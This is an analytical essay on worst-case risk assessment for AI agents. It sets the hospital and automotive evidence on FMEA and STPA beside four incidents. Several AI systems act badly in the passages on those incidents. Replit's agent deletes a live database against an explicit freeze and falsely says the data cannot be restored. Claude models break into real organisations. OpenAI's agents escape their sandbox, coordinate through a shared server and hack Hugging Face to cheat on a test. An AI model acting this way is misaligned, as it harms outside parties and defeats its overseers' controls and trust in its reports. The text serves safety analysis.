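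A short program that compares a refund with a fixed limit can meet these conditions if the assistant cannot edit or bypass it. The assessment can then assume that the limit holds. A reviewing model that reads the attacker's text cannot meet them, and neither can a clerk who sees only the assistant's account of events. The designer should assume that such a checker will fail when the component it checks does. A second copy of the component is the clearest case, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives such correlated faults as a reason to pair different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

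A checker can also cause harm even when the rest of the system works. Software that pulls an aircraft up at the wrong moment could cause a collision, so Brat and Pai want the safety analysis to cover hazards that the checker introduces. The shop should also work out what would happen if its payment program wrongly refused every refund.

The worst-case loss can be much larger if the designer assumes that a checker fails. Suppose the shop's payment program refunds up to 2,000 euros a day at the assistant's request, and up to another 20,000 if the clerk approves. Staff check the accounts once a day. A designer who counts on the clerk to catch every bad request will calculate a maximum loss of 2,000 euros between checks. But if an attacker who controls the assistant can also fool the clerk, the shop can lose 22,000, more than twice the owner's limit. If the payment program also caps approved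 refunds at 8,000 euros a day, the shop can lose at most 10,000 even if the clerk approves everything.

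## How well does the method foresee real failures?

An assessor can get the arithmetic right and still be wrong because the list of failures is incomplete. Researchers have tested such lists by having separate teams analyse the same process, and by comparing a team's list with the failures that had occurred in practice. Most of this research concerns failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the techniques described earlier for tracing consequences, and it comes from hospitals, cars and manual work rather than AI.

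### Two hospital teams

In 2009, teams at two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust each ran an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can harm patients if the dose is wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports that 14 of the 70 people invited took part.

Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012) reports that two teams each listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams disagreed on the five most important failures. One team's risk scores added up to 4,518 and the other's to 1,165. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, nine of which were the same. A hospital that used only one team would have spent its money quite differently depending on which one it chose.

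The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ failures, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147$$

The two lists together contained 83 different failures, or about 56 percent of the estimated total. The formula assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. But some failures are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low, so the teams may have missed more than it implies.

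Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 relevant reports, 13 described a type of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine described missed doses, the most common problem in the reports, which neither team had thought of. The reports already existed when the teams met, so the teams could have found this problem by reading them first.

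With only 22 reports, the true share of incidents that the teams foresaw could plausibly be between about 40 and 77 percent. The reports are also a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6 percent of the harmful events that a review of patients' records found.

The teams also rated most failures as much more severe than the people who reported similar incidents did. This is a mistake in an ordinary risk assessment, but it is expected in a worst-case assessment, which rates the harm a failure could have caused rather than the harm reported.

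A separate problem with FMEA's combined score is that it multiplies scales that only put failures in order, so the product has no clear meaning. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for difficulty of detection gets 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If the severity of each rises by one point, the totals become 256 and 216. A designer who sorts by severity alone avoids the multiplication but still needs people to agree on the severity. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) found considerable variation between team members' scores, and found that different scoring procedures could put the same failures in a different order.

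Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?*, put the average hospital FMEA at 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. They were surprised that the technique was so widely promoted without evidence that its results were valid and reliable.

### FMEA and STPA on the same system

STPA's supporters say it finds failures that FMEA misses. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, then compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common, so an engineer who used only one method would have missed eight or nine of the 30 distinct hazards.

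Sulaman and colleagues concluded that STPA and FMEA deliver similar results. STPA described the causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing signals between parts, but FMEA found about as many software errors. The two methods found no human-error hazards in common, possibly because the system involves little human input. The comparison covered only one system. Sulaman had also led the earlier STPA, so the two analyses may not have been fully independent.

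STPA did better in McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts each applied a different method to an imaginary workplace, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark analysis. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst used each method, so the result might reflect the analyst as much as the method. Reviews of other comparisons, such as the one in *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, describe several that favour STPA and several that recommend combining it with another method.

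Using more people may matter more than choosing the right method. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individual participants did poorly with a related method, but their pooled analyses were significantly more valid. Pooling suits a worst-case assessment particularly well because only one person needs to notice the most harmful failure to change the result.

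Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for AI systems, in which separate teams assess the same agent and compare their worst cases. The nearest evidence is the drone exercise described earlier, in which defenders trained in STPA-Sec failed to anticipate 11 of 21 attacks. Teams assessing an agent might agree more than the hospital teams did, because they can read its permissions from the same configuration files. But they might agree less because, unlike the hospital teams, they have to imagine an attacker.

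### Four incidents

The table compares four incidents with the worst case a designer could have predicted beforehand by assuming that the AI component was hostile and that the ordinary code around it worked as documented.

| Incident | Intended permissions | Actual permissions | Predicted worst case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Read the user's files and messages, and answer only the user | The same, but displaying an answer could also send data out | A stranger gets whatever the user can read | Researchers demonstrated such a leak |
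| Replit's agent | Write and run code, with no changes during a freeze | Change or delete the live database | Loss of the database | The agent deleted the data, and the owner recovered it |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Attack simulated computers, with no internet access | Open access to the internet | Damage to simulated computers | Claude models broke into three real organisations |
| OpenAI's evaluations | Use an isolated computer and install approved software | Write to a server that all the agents shared, and reach the internet through flaws in it | Agents share answers and spoil the test | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face |

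### EchoLeak and Replit

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a weakness they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak private data when it later read the email while answering an unrelated question. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said no customers had been affected.

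A designer who treated Copilot as acting for anyone who emails the user would have found most of this. Copilot read strangers' messages and had access to private data, so the remaining question was whether that data could get out. Listing only tools such as sending email as sinks would have suggested that it couldn't. But researchers had shown in 2023 that chatbots could leak data through the images and links they display, so a careful designer in 2025 had good reason to list the display as a sink too.

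Microsoft had evidently thought of this, because Copilot already restricted external links and images, but the restrictions had gaps. A designer who assumed they were complete would have put the worst case close to zero, even with the right sources and sinks on the diagram. So the prediction in the table is correct only for a designer who counted the display as a sink and did not trust the restrictions without checking them.

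The Replit case is simpler, with no attacker involved. Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was only text in the model's context window, so a worst-case assessor would have ignored it. The agent could run commands on the live database, and the most harmful of these deletes everything. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating the development database from the one customers use.

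The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The designer has to test the backup before an incident to find out whether an action can be undone, because the component that caused the damage is an unreliable source of advice about repairing it.

### When the map was wrong

Companies test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic used test environments from a partner, Irregular, and told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some of the test machines did have access.

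When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. Four affected the same company, whose name matched a fictional target's. The models obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got further into one security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one organisation's application.

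A designer working from the intended permissions would have predicted no harm outside the test. Everything in the environment was fictional, so there was nothing in it to steal or destroy. Anthropic now warns that such environments may look low-risk, but a capable agent can be a substantial threat even without access to sensitive information. An assessment that begins by listing valuable assets can also miss harm outside the system if it lists only the assets inside it.

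A correct map would have changed the prediction, because a model that is trying to break into computers and has internet access could harm anyone whose computers it can break into. The designer could have found the mistake by trying to reach an outside website from a test machine. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before testing as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

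Watching what the models did would have been a much less reliable way to find the problem. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently had that chance of a break-in, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 percent chance of showing none. The break-ins were not spread evenly, since four of the six occurred in the same scenario, but a trial that left out the three affected scenarios would have been even less likely to show any.

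Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the models were doing roughly what the test asked while believing their targets were simulated. It also says a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. These points matter for preventing a repeat, but they would not have changed the worst-case assessment.

The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, so the time $T$ before anyone noticed was about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either.

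### When the barrier failed

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had just disclosed a worse incident. During tests of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

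OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the intended design. Each run had its own isolated computer, with tools such as a browser and a programming language. Network access varied by task, and some tasks were meant to have none. Agents got software packages from an internal server so that they would not have to contact the public internet.

The agents had two further abilities, which an assessor would have discovered in very different ways. The first was writing to the internal server. OpenAI had given the agents a shared password for installing software, which also let them leave files on the server for other agents to read. They used these files as a message board, at first without exploiting any flaw. An assessor who tested what the password allowed would have found that the supposedly isolated agents could communicate, and would then have had to assess them all together rather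 than one at a time.

The other ability was reaching the internet, which depended on unknown flaws in the server. Listing the agents' permissions could not have revealed these flaws. A designer who assumed that the server worked would have concluded that the agents could cheat on the test but not reach the internet. To predict the real outcome, the designer would have had to assume that the server could fail. The server was connected to the internet, so an agent that controlled it could connect too.

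That assumption would have been reasonable from the start, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could find new flaws in software, and the server was software they could reach. It would also have been a reason to choose a different design, such as a server with a fixed set of packages and no outside connection. After the incident, OpenAI removed the server from that research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections.

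OpenAI also had evidence before July that the barrier was weak:

- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test that was using the server as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
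- On 5 July, staff found that agents had obtained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

So somebody at OpenAI knew from late May that the documented permissions were wrong. To repeat the assessment at that point, assessors would only have had to add internet access to the agents' documented permissions. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further, reporting that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

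The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, 12 days after they got online.

A worst-case assessment does not need to predict an agent's motive. A designer who asked why an agent would attack Hugging Face might well have found no reason. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour.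 Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

OpenAI asked these investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the warning signs in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

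OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This is a good reason to use those safeguards wherever a test permits, but a lower likelihood does not reduce the worst-case impact.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

These comparisons make the method look better than it is, because anyone making them already knows what happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those he told about a particular outcome rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Similarly, a real assessor would have been looking at a package server among hundreds of other programs, most of which have never caused any trouble, even though it now seems obvious that OpenAI's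 designers should have worried about that server.

If we count only what people could have read before each incident, the evidence is strongest for Replit, because least privilege had been standard advice for 50 years. It is also good for EchoLeak, because researchers had published similar leaks. For OpenAI, the evidence is good from late May onwards and much weaker before that. For Anthropic, nobody at either company had noticed the open connection, though anyone could have tested for it in a few minutes.

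All four cases were also chosen because they went badly. Suppose that 1,000 companies run an agent that could delete their database, and four of them lose their data this year. An assessor who warned all 1,000 would have predicted all four losses, but so would someone who gave every program the same warning without examining it. The four losses cannot show how many of the other 996 companies paid for protection they did not need, or how many assessments found a serious problem that the designer then quietly fixed.

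The selection can also make failures look rarer than they are. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them, and other companies may have similar incidents in records that nobody has read.

A worst-case prediction is also hard to prove wrong. If an assessor says that an agent could leak everything in a mailbox, neither a year without a leak nor a leak of one email refutes this. The prediction fails only if something worse happens than the assessor thought possible. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, the predictions based on the documented permissions both failed in this way. An assessor could avoid failing by predicting a catastrophe for every system, so a fair test also has to penalise predictions that are too severe.

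Researchers could run such a test by having several teams assess the same agents before release and seal their predictions. Attackers would then try to do as much harm as possible on copies of the systems. Each team would lose points for any harm that exceeded its prediction, and for any predicted harm that the attackers could not produce even after the team had explained how. The second penalty should be smaller, because the attackers may not have been skilled enough. Dallat and Salmon had experts review the risks they had counted as false alarms, and the experts thought some might be real.
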